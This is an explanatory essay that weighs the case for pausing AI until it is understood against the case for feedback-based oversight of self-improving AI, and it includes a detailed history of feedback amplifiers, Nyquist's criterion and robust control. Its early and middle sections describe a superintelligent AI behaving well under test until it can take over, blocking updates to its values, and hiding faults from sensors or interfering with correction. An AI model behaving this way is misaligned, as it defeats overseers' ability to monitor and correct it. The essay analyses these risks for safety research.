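# Feedback control of poorly understood systems and the oversight of superhuman AI

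## What is the demand for understanding, and how does feedback control answer it?

Feedback control means steering a system by measuring what it does and correcting any difference from what one wants. Thermostats and autopilots work this way, and engineers often build such devices for systems that nobody can model exactly. Some researchers in AI safety hope that the same approach could keep AI systems safe even after they become more capable than the people who oversee them. Others think it could not, because nobody understands how such systems work, and they want development to wait until somebody does. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how much an engineer has to know about any system before measuring and correcting will keep it within bounds.

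### The understanding requirement

The best-known case for waiting is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They define superintelligence as machine intelligence that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They argue for an understanding requirement, which is that nobody can make such a system safe without understanding how it works.

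Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint starts from the way companies make AI. Training begins with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to make correct answers more likely. No engineer designs the model's behaviour part by part. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do with water and sunlight and no knowledge of DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares call their chapter on the companies' safety plans *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. Alchemists in the year 1100 had plenty of plans for turning lead into gold, but having more plans didn't improve their odds, because they knew too little for any of them to work.

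Yudkowsky and Soares think the missing knowledge is attainable. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats intelligence as a natural phenomenon that science has only begun to study. In his review of the book, Adler points out that they want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, but only after people understand it well enough to direct its goals.

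Two premises carry the argument, and either could be true without the other.

One of them, the extrapolation premise, is that people shouldn't trust a design outside the range they have tested unless they know why it works. For superintelligence, the relevant range is how much power the system has. Developers can only run tests while it has no real chance of taking over, but they worry about what it will do when it has one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) likens such tests to judging a future ruler by how he plays a board game while he knows you are watching. Behaving well until the opportunity comes is an obvious strategy for a dangerous system, so we should expect good behaviour beforehand whether the system is safe or dangerous.

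*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a fuller version of the example. A country is considering making a man named Bob its dictator, and first tests him as mock dictator of one town. He behaves well, but he knows the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job. Once he commands the army, he will have options he didn't have in the trial, so the trial is weak evidence of what he will do with them.

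A theory of how the mind works is supposed to close that gap by letting researchers predict what state a system would enter if it really had the option to betray them, reproduce something close to that state in the laboratory, and examine it. Without such a theory, they have no argument that the laboratory result applies to the case they care about. Even a theory that has passed many tests might fail in that case. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out that Newtonian mechanics passed an enormous number of tests and still gives wrong answers near the speed of light, and that the warnings were anomalies as small as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. On this account, understanding is necessary but may not be enough. Critics of the book agree that something like this premise is its core. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which calls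 the book's argument much weaker than advertised, restates the premise as the claim that we cannot predict what AI systems will do once they have far more power and far more options than in training.

The other premise, the one-try premise, is that nobody may be able to try again after the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas, in a passage that Adler quotes, "need to work after the gap, on the first try". He compares this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that cost more than a hundred million dollars. That loss was bad for many careers, but another lander could be built with enough money and a few years of work.

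Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, also considers the obvious workaround of detecting a failure early and switching the system off before it can escape. He objects that the detection scheme then has to work on the first try that matters. But he is torn, because it seems to him that such a scheme should add some robustness. His hesitation is close to the centre of the dispute, because a feedback loop is a scheme of this kind.

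It is easy to hear the one-try premise as a denial that anyone can learn from experiments on weaker systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano once complained that Yudkowsky often slides between the two claims. The quarrel flared up again under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where his defenders replied that he has always asked whether people learn *enough* beforehand, never whether they learn anything. His list of arguments from 2022 does grant that weaker systems can yield all sorts of information. One participant in the discussion thought that what remained was a quantitative disagreement about how much of that information carries over to the dangerous case. That seems right, and it makes the premise both more reasonable and harder to settle. (Whether there is a sharp "before" and "after" at all is a further question, which *A non-review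 of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* raises.)

Neither premise is enough without the other. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and designers learned to build good ones partly from those failures. Where failure leaves survivors, ignorance about untested conditions does harm but can be corrected. A field with a theory it can trust may not need many tries. Nuclear physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs away, so they don't have to discover it by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers have no such theory and will get no second chance.

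*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a section of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on monitoring. Its example is *Titan*, the submersible in which OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate had fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and it cited them when people said that the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was no protection against a failure that takes milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made several more deep dives without trouble, and in June 2023 it imploded and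 killed everyone aboard. The sensors had worked, but the company lacked a theory of carbon-fibre hulls from which it could tell which readings were dangerous. The supplement argues that AI developers who promise to measure their systems are in the same position.

### A house with a thermostat

The opposing case borrows its ideas from control engineering, and an ordinary house is enough to introduce them.

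If a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside, holding it at 20 °C on a 0 °C day takes 4,000 watts. An owner who trusts this calculation can set the heater to 4,000 watts and go out. If the outside temperature then drops to −5 °C, the house settles at 15 °C. If it stays at 0 °C but the owner misjudged the insulation and the house loses 250 watts per degree, the house settles at 16 °C.

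Engineers call the system being controlled the **plant**, which here is the house with its heater. The **set point** is the value at which the owner wants to hold the output, here 20 °C. The cold snap is a **disturbance**, an outside influence that pushes the output away from the set point. Running the heater on a plan fixed in advance is **open-loop** control, which works only as well as the plan.

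Now install a thermostat that adds 1,800 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C and takes off the same amount for every degree above. The thermostat is a **controller**: it chooses the input to the plant from the measured output. Because the measurement affects the heater and the heater affects the next measurement, this is **closed-loop** control. With T for the room temperature, the heater's power is

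4,000 + 1,800 × (20 − T) watts.

Setting this equal to the heat loss gives the temperature at which the house settles, which is 19.5 °C on the −5 °C day and about 19.5 °C in the house with bad insulation. The thermostat works without a weather forecast or a survey of the walls because a cold day and a leaky wall both make the room too cool, and it responds to both in the same way.

Closing a loop can also do harm. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that the heater works harder as the room gets warmer. For each extra degree, the house loses another 200 watts but the heater adds another 1,800, so the temperature climbs until the heater reaches full power. The first loop has **stability**, meaning that bounded disturbances produce only bounded deviations. The miswired loop lacks it, although its thermometer is just as accurate.

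### The feedback reply

The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares based on feedback control is that measuring a system's behavior and correcting it can replace much of the understanding they demand. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have made this argument in an older and a newer form.

The older form begins with a car that has to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Its programmer would have to work out every turn of the wheel beforehand, from the friction of each stretch of road and the movements of every other driver. This is possible in principle, but in practice small errors would accumulate until the car crashed. A car with sensors only needs to keep correcting toward its route. For many motion tasks, control theorists can prove that a controller with sensors can guarantee safe arrival even when an adversary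 pushes the vehicle, as long as the strength of the pushes is limited. They can also prove that almost any fixed plan followed without sensors would fail under some push.

A complete statement of human values, written once and loaded permanently into an AI, resembles the plan without sensors. What people want changes with technology and circumstances in ways nobody can foresee, so an AI that acts over a long period needs continuing information about it. That information might come from the AI openly asking people, or in some less explicit way. Proponents of this view acknowledged that an AI pursuing its current best estimate of what people want has a reason to block the next update, because the update would turn it away from that estimate. They also noted that people may not know their own goal, unlike a driver who knows where Los Angeles is.

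In that picture, the AI is the controller and people supply the measurements. In the newer form, the AI is instead the plant, its values are the output, and its overseers and their tools are the controller. The concern is that good values might drift or break during recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems.

Proponents of feedback control imagine engineers who have never come across feedback and plan to reach Mars by launching in exactly the right direction and then coasting. Turbulence and uneven thrust knock the rocket slightly off course. If the route is simplified to a straight path of 500 million kilometres, an error of a hundredth of a degree at the start becomes a miss of about 87,000 kilometres, nearly thirteen times the diameter of Mars. Physicists in this world might well prove that nobody can hit Mars on purpose, and they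 would be more or less correct about rockets without steering. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they use sensors and thrusters to correct their course on the way.

Proponents of feedback control think much of the pessimism about superintelligence would be justified if an AI were like a rocket that nobody could steer after launch. In this analogy, the launch is the moment when developers fix the AI's values, the turbulence is whatever self-improvement does to those values, and Mars is the small region of outcomes that people could live with. The proponents agree that nobody will reach that region by initial aim alone, but they doubt that developers have to rely on it.

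They claim three advantages for steering, the first of which is that the starting point matters less. A rocket that leaves at a poor angle can recover, though one that leaves pointing at the ground cannot. The values of an AI at the beginning of self-improvement would likewise have to be decent and need not be perfect, and some proponents suspect that existing models such as Claude may already be good enough. (Which starting conditions are good enough is itself in dispute.)

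Feedback also tolerates a poor model of the plant. The standard industrial controller, known as PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms, computes its correction u from the error e, the set point minus the measurement:

u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t) dt + K₃·de(t)/dt

The engineer tunes the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃. The first term responds to the present error, as the thermostat above does. The second adds up past error, so it keeps growing while any error remains; in the house on the −5 °C day it would keep raising the power until the last half degree was gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which gives the controller a little anticipation. The formula contains no description of the plant. It often works on complicated plants because most smooth curves look nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a crude model is good enough close to the set point.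 Proponents see a helpful circularity here, because control keeps the system near the set point, where simple control is adequate, so a system that starts in a sensible place can stay in one.

The remaining advantage is that a controller can be much simpler than its plant. A thermostat is far simpler than the air currents in a house, and a PID controller can balance a pole on a moving cart with far less computation than simulating the cart and pole would take. More speculatively, hunger and thirst are simple signals that regulate the behaviour of very complicated animals, imperfectly but rather well. This is the most important of the claimed advantages for AI, because the overseers of a superhuman system would by definition be weaker than the system.

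Proponents name four things that a feedback loop for AI would need. The first is sensors, which include tests of behaviour, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and methods for reading a model's internal workings. Developers have an unusual advantage because they can inspect every weight and intermediate calculation, but making sense of them would take large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks. The second is actuators, meaning ways of changing the model, such as retraining it or directly editing its internal activity. Together, these methods must be able to change the model's values in every independent direction in which those values might go wrong.

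The loop also needs a target and some measure of distance from it. Proponents concede that overseers must understand the system at least well enough to know which way their corrections push it. A dial marked "left" may have an unpredictable amount of effect, but it has to turn the vehicle left, and turning the dial further has to turn the vehicle more sharply. The crossed wires in the house break this condition. Finally, the delay between a fault and its correction has to be short compared with how fast faults grow. Proponents think AI may be easier to control than most systems in this respect, since developers could pause it after each round of self-improvement and examine it before the next, and rounds that involve retraining a large model would probably take weeks or months anyway. They assume that a mostly well-aligned system would accept the pause, or at least not fight it.

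The one-try premise can also be stated in terms of feedback control, and someone who thinks in those terms can still be alarmed. A reader who commented on *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* proposed that the premise describes a system going off course faster than its controller can bring it back. The Viking mission to Mars ended as soon as its controllers lost their only channel for sending corrections. On Mars Observer, a later probe, vapour built up for eleven months while no sensor registered a problem. In the reader's view, superintelligence would be worse on every count, since it could act faster than people respond, interfere with the means of correction and hide what the sensors are meant to detect.

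### Three kinds of knowledge

These positions are hard to weigh partly because "understanding" can mean at least three very different things, as the example of the house shows.

An **exact model** predicts the output from the input. A homeowner who knows that the house loses 200 watts per degree, and knows tomorrow's weather, has an exact model and doesn't need a thermostat. Open-loop control depends on this kind of knowledge, and the unsteered rocket fails because that knowledge is missing.

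A **bound on the model's error** is a limit on how wrong the model can be. Suppose a thermostat manufacturer knows only that its customers' houses lose between 150 and 300 watts per degree, and that the outside temperature will stay between −15 °C and 15 °C. Heaters fixed at 4,000 watts would leave some houses below freezing and others above 41 °C. With the thermostat described earlier and a heater that can deliver about ten kilowatts, every house in the range settles between roughly 17 °C and 22 °C. The manufacturer can rely on this result without having seen the houses, as long as the limits are true.

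An **explanation** is an account of why the system behaves as it does. For example, a house loses heat by conduction through its walls and in the air that leaks out. Someone who knows this can predict what will happen if a tenant removes the loft insulation, even if no house in the records has lost its insulation. The explanation need not supply exact numbers. It is also possible to have an exact model without an explanation. A table of past readings might predict the temperature of one house very well, as long as nobody alters the house.

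Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for an explanation. They object that nobody could say what a change in the *Titan*'s strain meant, and that nobody can say why an AI that behaves well in the laboratory should continue to do so outside it. The feedback reply is strongest against a demand for an exact model, which engineers do without every day. They rely instead on a bound and on knowing which way a correction pushes. For an AI that improves itself, the bound would have to be something like a limit on how far its values can move between inspections. A thermostat manufacturer can get its limits by surveying houses, and it trusts them for the next house because builders keep using the same few materials. A survey of today's AI models would also give limits, but the extrapolation premise comes up again when we ask whether those limits would hold for a much more capable successor.

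## How did Harold Black build a precise amplifier from imprecise parts?

The feedback reply draws on engineers' past work with unreliable parts, such as the telephone amplifier that Harold Black conceived in 1927. It used vacuum tubes, or valves, which drifted over time and distorted the signal. Black designed the amplifier so that these flaws hardly affected its output, without changing the valves themselves.

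### The trouble with long lines

A voice signal fades as it travels along a wire, so a long telephone line needs amplifiers, called repeaters, at intervals to restore its strength. The first line across the United States opened in 1915 with eight valve repeaters, according to Mindell's history of control engineering, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996). The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was also laying cables, which withstand ice storms better than wires on poles but can weaken the signal 20 to 30 times as much. The company also wanted each line to carry several conversations at once, each in its own band of frequencies.

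All this meant more amplifiers in a row, with more work for each one. An amplifier's gain is the ratio of its output to its input. According to Kline (1993), in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, the gain varied with the supply voltage, the temperature and the age of the valves. If each of seventy repeaters amplifies by 1 per cent too much, the signal at the far end is twice as strong as it should be.

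Distortion also builds up. A valve amplifies strong and weak signals by slightly different factors, which creates frequencies that were not in the input. When several conversations share an amplifier, the new frequencies appear in other people's calls. In *The Feedback Amplifier*, Åström calculates the effect of stages whose gain varies by about 1 per cent on either side of its average. Over a hundred such stages, the variation grows to 74 per cent, so a small change near the top of the signal's range comes out roughly seven times as large as the same change near the bottom.

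### The ferry and the patent

Black joined Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, straight from college in 1921. Its research branch became the nucleus of Bell Labs four years later. In a 1977 interview, which the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW) publishes as *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, he remembers spending his Sundays reading the company's technical memoranda, going back to 1898. He wanted amplifiers that could handle up to three thousand channels. His employers had recently failed with four channels, but they let him try as long as it didn't interfere with his other work.

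Black first looked for a valve that didn't distort, without success. After hearing a 1923 lecture by Charles Steinmetz, the chief engineer of General Electric, he decided to let the valve distort and remove the distortion afterwards. His first circuit scaled the output down to the size of the input and subtracted the input, which left only the distortion. A second amplifier enlarged the distortion so that the circuit could subtract it from the output. This was sound in principle, but the circuit did not check whether the correction had worked, and as Kline explains, the scheme depended on exact balances that were hard to achieve and harder to keep.

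On 2 August 1927, on the ferry across the Hudson to his office, Black sketched a different circuit on a blank page of *The New York Times*. It returned part of the output to the input with its sign reversed, an arrangement now known as negative feedback. By that December, according to *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More* (Guarnieri, 2017), he had an amplifier that cut distortion energy by a factor of 100,000. He filed a patent application with 52 pages and 126 claims in 1928, but the Patent Office did not grant the patent until December 1937. In the ETHW interview, he says that experts the office had consulted asserted the device would not work.

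Historians have qualified this story. Negative feedback was already very old, and Guarnieri traces it through James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788 to a Greek water clock of the third century BC. In 1924, two AT&T researchers, Friis and Jensen, had noticed that feedback inside a valve could lower its gain, but they considered this a nuisance and tried to cancel it. Black remembered his idea as a flash of insight, but Mervin Kelly, who worked with him on the valves and later ran Bell Labs, remembered it as the result of a mathematical analysis.

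In a recollection reproduced in the lecture slides *The Benefits of Negative Feedback*, Black says he saw on the ferry that the scheme would work if he "kept the device from oscillating". The more important correction is Mindell's argument that Black knew less about feedback and stability that morning than he later recalled, and that he needed a colleague's solution to the stability problem to make the idea credible. Black's own 1934 paper supports Mindell, because in it Black admits that his first guess about when an amplifier would oscillate did not fit the experiments.

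### Throwing gain away

The part that Black did have is a short piece of algebra. Let A be the factor by which the valves multiply whatever reaches them, and let B be the fraction of the output that the circuit sends back and subtracts from the input. With an input x and an output y, the valves receive x − By, so

y = A(x − By).

Collecting the terms in y gives y(1 + AB) = Ax. The gain of the whole amplifier, G = y/x, is therefore

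G = A/(1 + AB).

Engineers call AB the **loop gain**, because a signal that goes once around the loop comes back AB times as large, with its sign reversed by the subtraction. If the loop gain is much greater than 1, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, the As cancel, and G is very nearly 1/B.

To see how well this protects the amplifier against its valves, differentiate G with respect to A and divide by G. The result relates a small percentage change in one to a percentage change in the other:

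dG/G = [1/(1 + AB)] × dA/A.

If A = 100,000 and B = 0.01, the loop gain is 1,000 and G is 100,000/1,001, or about 99.9. If the valves then lose half their gain, G falls to 50,000/501, or about 99.8, a change too small for the customer at the other end of the line to notice.

The same calculation for B gives

dG/G = −[AB/(1 + AB)] × dB/B,

and here the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1. If B is 1 per cent too large, G falls from 99.9 to 98.9. A large loop gain removes nearly all of an error in the valves and nearly none of an error in the feedback path.

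The same arithmetic applies to the thermostat described earlier, which has a loop gain of 1,800/200, or 9. If its thermometer reads one degree too high, the house settles 0.9 degrees too cold, and a more powerful heater would increase that error toward a full degree.

Distortion also arises in the valves. If they add an unwanted amount d to the output, only d/(1 + AB) of it survives. The price of all this is gain, which by the 1920s was something engineers could easily get more of. The recipe in Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, is to build an amplifier with, say, 40 decibels more gain than the job requires and use feedback to "throw away the excess gain". (Twenty decibels is a factor of ten in the size of a signal, so 40 is a factor of a hundred.)

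Black reports that changing the supply from 240 to 260 volts altered his amplifier's gain by less than 0.01 decibels, about a tenth of 1 per cent, compared with about 0.7 decibels, or 8 per cent, for a conventional amplifier of similar size. At full load, the distortion products were 75 decibels below the signal, or about one part in 5,600, compared with 35 decibels, or one part in 56, for a conventional design. These figures are consistent with the algebra, since giving up a factor of a hundred in gain should divide drift and distortion by about a hundred, and a hundredth of 0.7 decibels is 0.007. AT&T ran seventy of the amplifiers in a row at a field trial in Morristown, New Jersey, with what Black calls highly satisfactory results.

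Black also found a use for the amplifier's dependence on B. A telephone cable weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Since the gain is close to 1/B, an engineer can offset the cable's losses by putting a network with the same losses into the feedback path, which makes the amplifier boost high frequencies more. However, Black notes that distortion arising in the feedback path passes to the output almost undiminished.

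### Singing

The derivation assumes without proof that the output settles down, and Black struggled to make that happen. His amplifiers kept breaking into oscillation, which telephone engineers called singing. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls for the same reason.

A signal takes time to travel around the feedback loop. The delay is a negligible part of a cycle for a slow oscillation, but half a cycle for a fast enough one, which therefore returns upside down. Subtracting this inverted signal has the same effect as adding the original. If the loop gain at that frequency is 1 or more, the feedback can sustain an oscillation or make it grow without any input. This usually happens at frequencies the amplifier was never meant to carry, so the designer has to control the delays over a much wider range of frequencies than the range the amplifier is used for.

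Harry Nyquist, a physicist at AT&T, worked out the exact condition. An example in his paper *Regeneration Theory* (Nyquist, 1932) shows how little loop gain can make an amplifier sing. The loop contains four identical circuits, each of which delays and weakens fast signals. At one frequency, each circuit delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle and shrinks it by a factor of √2. Together they delay it by half a cycle and shrink it by a factor of four, so the amplifier sings as soon as the loop gain for slow signals reaches 4. The loop gain of 1,000 in the example above would be far too high. With only one or two such circuits, the amplifier never sings, however large the loop gain. A designer who wants a lot of feedback therefore has to consider carefully how the loop gain falls with frequency. Hendrik Bode, a mathematician at Bell Labs, later turned this into a design method. Mindell points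 out that Bode was really setting out how tightly stability limits the use of feedback.

### Nyquist's curve

Before Nyquist, the available theories contradicted both the experiments and each other. Write L for the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a steady tone, with the reversal of sign included. Adding up the original signal and all its later trips gives

1 + L + L² + L³ + …

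This sum settles to a finite value only if L is smaller than 1 in size. Experimenters had stable circuits with loop gains of about 100, even though the sum implies that any loop gain above 1 leads to a runaway. The alternative was to replace the sum with 1/(1 − L) without justification, as the derivation of G in effect does. But that formula can give a finite answer for a circuit that runs away. For L = 2 it gives −1, while a real circuit with L = 2 runs away.

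Nyquist saw that both approaches ignored how a signal builds up after it begins. He asked whether the effect of a brief disturbance eventually dies out, and found that an engineer can answer this by drawing a curve. The engineer opens the loop, sends in a pure tone, and compares what comes back with what went in. The ratio of their sizes gives a point's distance from the centre of a sheet of graph paper, and the shift in timing gives its direction. Repeating this for every frequency traces out the curve, and adding its mirror image in the horizontal axis closes it.

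The number 1 on the horizontal axis represents a tone that comes back exactly as it left. If this point lies outside the closed curve, the amplifier will be stable when the engineer closes the loop. If the point lies inside the curve or on it, the amplifier is unstable. (Most modern textbooks leave out the reversal of sign, so their students watch the point −1.)

Black had suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever some tone came back in step and at least as strong as it left. Kline reports that Nyquist, who began conferring with Black in May 1928, thought his design rule too strict. The drawing shows how such a rule can be too strict. A curve can cross the horizontal axis beyond the point 1, then swing round and cross it again without enclosing that point. Some tones then come back in step and stronger than they left, yet the amplifier is stable, and turning its gain *down* can make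 it sing.

The procedure requires no model of what is inside the amplifier. Nyquist allowed for the curve to be measured, and he ended his paper by proving that measuring the response to a steady tone gives the quantity his rule needs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Nyquist criterion*, an experimenter who lacks equations for some parts of any such system can still get the curve by feeding in oscillations of different frequencies. Black's paper includes measured curves for one stable amplifier and one unstable one. His colleagues Peterson, Kreer and Ware (1934) devoted most of *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* to verifying the rule by experiment, and they stressed that it was not restricted to particular kinds of amplifier or circuit.

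### What Black still had to know

So Black needed only a bound on A, not an exact model of his valves. If he knew only that A lay between 50,000 and 200,000, he could still promise an overall gain between 99.80 and 99.95.

He could make that promise because he knew B. The feedback path was a passive network, so it contained no valves and added no energy to the signal. Making a signal a hundred times larger required an unreliable valve, but making it a hundred times smaller took only a few simple, stable components that engineers understood thoroughly. Black used valves for the amplification and made accuracy depend on the passive network. This would have failed if the output could only be sampled through another drifting valve. Correcting an AI system would fail in the same way if its overseers had only faulty measurements of its behaviour, because stronger correction would hold the system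 more firmly to the wrong value.

An engineer could also test the amplifier on a bench. Feedback could not make it sing (oscillate) while the loop was open, and if it sang once the loop was closed, he could switch it off, change the circuit and try again as many times as he liked. A valve also works in much the same way on a bench as in a repeater station, provided that the voltages and signal sizes are similar, so the curve he measured was good evidence of how the amplifier would behave on the line. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers of superintelligence will have either advantage.

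Nyquist's rule applies only under conditions that somebody has to check. Doubling the input must double the output, which is roughly true of a valve until the signal gets large, and the open loop must be stable. The measured curve also describes the amplifier only as it was on the day of the measurement. The curve moves as the valves age, so a careful engineer keeps it well clear of the point 1. How much room to leave depends on how far the valves might drift, because the amplifier has to stay stable across that whole range.

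## What must an engineer know to control a system without an exact model?

Robust control, a branch of control theory developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, lets engineers calculate how far to keep Nyquist's curve from the critical point, where a loop becomes unstable. The engineer describes every plant the real one might be, then looks for one fixed controller that works for all of them.

### A set of possible plants

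No mathematical model matches a physical system exactly, so *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) represents a plant by a set of models. This **uncertainty set** contains every plant that the designer's knowledge does not rule out. For the thermostat manufacturer in the earlier example, it was every house that loses between 150 and 300 watts per degree. A controller provides **robust stability** if the loop is stable for every plant in the set.

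The oldest sets of this kind underlie two standard safety margins. The **gain margin** is the factor by which the plant's response can grow before the loop becomes unstable. Nyquist's amplifier with four identical circuits starts to oscillate at a loop gain of 4, so setting the loop gain to 2 leaves a gain margin of 2. The **phase margin** is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. Each margin allows for only one kind of error. Doyle and colleagues warn that both margins can be fairly large while the curve still passes close to the critical point, so that small changes in gain and timing together can make the loop unstable.

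A more useful set allows both to be wrong at once, by an amount that depends on the frequency. Let P be the nominal plant, meaning the model the engineer works with. At each frequency, P gives the factor by which the plant multiplies a steady tone and the shift in the tone's timing. The true plant is then

P × (1 + WΔ).

Here W is a limit on the model's relative error at each frequency. The engineer has to supply W. Δ (delta) is unknown, but its size is at most 1. If W is 0.1 at some frequency, the real system differs from the model by at most 10 per cent there.

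W usually rises with frequency. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, explains that a model is often quite accurate for slow signals and gets worse for fast ones, where effects the engineer left out start to matter. While W stays below 1, every plant in the set responds less than a quarter of a cycle out of step with the model. Once W exceeds 1, the set includes plants that respond in the opposite direction.

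Dahleh and colleagues point out that the set also includes models of arbitrarily large order, meaning models with any number of internal variables. An engineer can therefore use a two-variable model for a machine with thousands of variables, provided that the machine's overall response stays within the limit.

### The loop through the error

The test for robust stability comes from a theorem by the engineer George Zames, who wanted to know what one could prove about a feedback loop without a precise model of it. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial by his friends, quotes his suggestion that "only coarse information" might be enough to judge how a system will behave, perhaps without any details of its internal structure.

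Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that if the gain around a loop is less than one, the closed loop is bounded. Engineers call this the small-gain theorem. "Gain" here means the largest factor by which a system can enlarge any signal. Suppose that a disturbance of size d enters a loop whose gain is g, and let e be the size of the resulting signal at that point. The loop returns at most ge, so

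e ≤ d + ge, and therefore e ≤ d/(1 − g).

With g = 0.5, the signal is at most twice the size of the disturbance. Unlike Nyquist's rule, the theorem also covers systems that change over time or respond disproportionately to large inputs.

Engineers can apply the theorem to the loop that runs through the modelling error. It is not useful for the main feedback loop, which needs a large loop gain to work well, such as the gain of 1,000 in the earlier amplifier example.

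Let C be the controller's response and L = PC the loop gain at each frequency, leaving out the reversal of sign. Now treat the unknown Δ as a separate device attached to the nominal loop. A signal that leaves Δ passes around the nominal loop and returns to Δ. Apart from a change of sign, the trip multiplies it by W and by

T = L/(1 + L).

T is the closed-loop response, the ratio of the output to the set point when the set point varies as a steady tone. The size of Δ is at most 1, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if

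|W| × |T| < 1 at every frequency,

where the bars mean that only sizes count.

Ordinary algebra leads to the same test. With the reversal of sign left out, Nyquist's critical point is −1, so a loop is on the edge of instability when 1 plus its loop gain equals zero. For the true plant, that sum is

1 + L(1 + WΔ) = (1 + L)(1 + WTΔ).

The first factor on the right is never zero, because the engineer has already made the nominal loop stable. The second cannot be zero if WTΔ is always smaller than 1. So Nyquist's curve cannot cross the critical point for any plant in the set. Doyle and colleagues also prove the converse, that if |W| × |T| reaches 1 at any frequency, some Δ of the permitted size makes the loop unstable.

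At frequencies where feedback is strong, L is large and T is close to 1, so the test allows the model to be wrong by almost 100 per cent. Where W is larger than 1, T must be smaller than 1/W, so the controller must do little at those frequencies.

One of Doyle and colleagues' examples shows how generous the allowance is. The plant's output y obeys

dy/dt = 2y + ku,

where u is the controller's input and k lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10. Without control, any deviation doubles about every third of a second. The engineer knows the strength of the input only to within a factor of a hundred. Taking the midpoint, k = 5.05, as the nominal value gives W = 4.95/5.05, or 0.98. For a controller that applies u = −Ky, the test then guarantees stability for every K above 20. In this case the test loses nothing, because the weakest plant in the set really does need a K above 20.

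### A plant with an unknown delay

Usually the test does lose something. Consider a loop in which the controller makes the output move toward the set point at a rate of c times the error. A larger c gives a faster correction. Engineers write this loop as c/s, where dividing by s stands for accumulating over time. A tone of frequency ω, in radians per second (there are 2π radians in a cycle), comes back from one trip multiplied by c/ω and a quarter of a cycle late. The closed-loop response has size

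|T| = c/√(c² + ω²).

Now suppose that the plant responds late, and the engineer knows only that the delay is at most 0.1 seconds. To find W, compare a tone with a delayed copy of itself. The difference between them, as a fraction of the tone's size, is 2|sin(ωτ/2)| for a delay τ, which is never more than ωτ. So W = 0.1ω is a valid limit, and the test becomes

0.1ω × c/√(c² + ω²) < 1.

As ω increases, the left side rises toward 0.1c without reaching it. The test therefore guarantees stability for every c up to 10 radians per second.

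We can also work out the exact limit for this plant. A tone at the frequency ω = c returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. It lags by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, before counting the delay, which adds up to another 0.1c radians. The loop becomes unstable when the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians, which happens at c = 5π, or about 15.7. An engineer who relies on the bound alone gives up about a third of the speed that the plant allows.

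Most of that loss comes from a crude W. The limit 0.1ω keeps growing with frequency, while the difference between a tone and its delayed copy never exceeds 2. Dahleh and colleagues give the tightest limit, which follows the sine curve up to 2 and then stays there. Using it raises the guaranteed c to about 14.8. A simple formula that Doyle and colleagues fit to the same delay is looser at low frequencies and guarantees only about 9.1.

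The remaining gap, between 14.8 and 15.7, comes from describing a delay only by the size of its error. The set contains many plants that no delay could produce, and at a c just above 14.8 one of them would be unstable. Engineers call the design conservative because the controller has to work for those plants too.

### Optimal and fragile

Engineers haven't always been so careful. From the late 1950s, computers made it practical to calculate the best possible controller for a given model. The leading method, LQG, is named for its linear model, quadratic penalty and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Its Kalman filter estimates the plant's internal state from noisy measurements. The rest of the controller chooses the input that minimises the average penalty, which combines output errors with the effort of correcting them. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström say the method became popular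 partly because it automated the design and handled many inputs and outputs at once. They also note that it was used in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available.

There was some reason to think that an optimal controller would also be robust. If the controller can measure the plant's whole internal state and needs no filter, the loop remains stable when the input is half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger. It also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. LTH's *History of Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, traces these margins to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Not everyone was convinced by optimal control, and the slides also cite a critique from 1971 with the title *Good, bad or optimal?*

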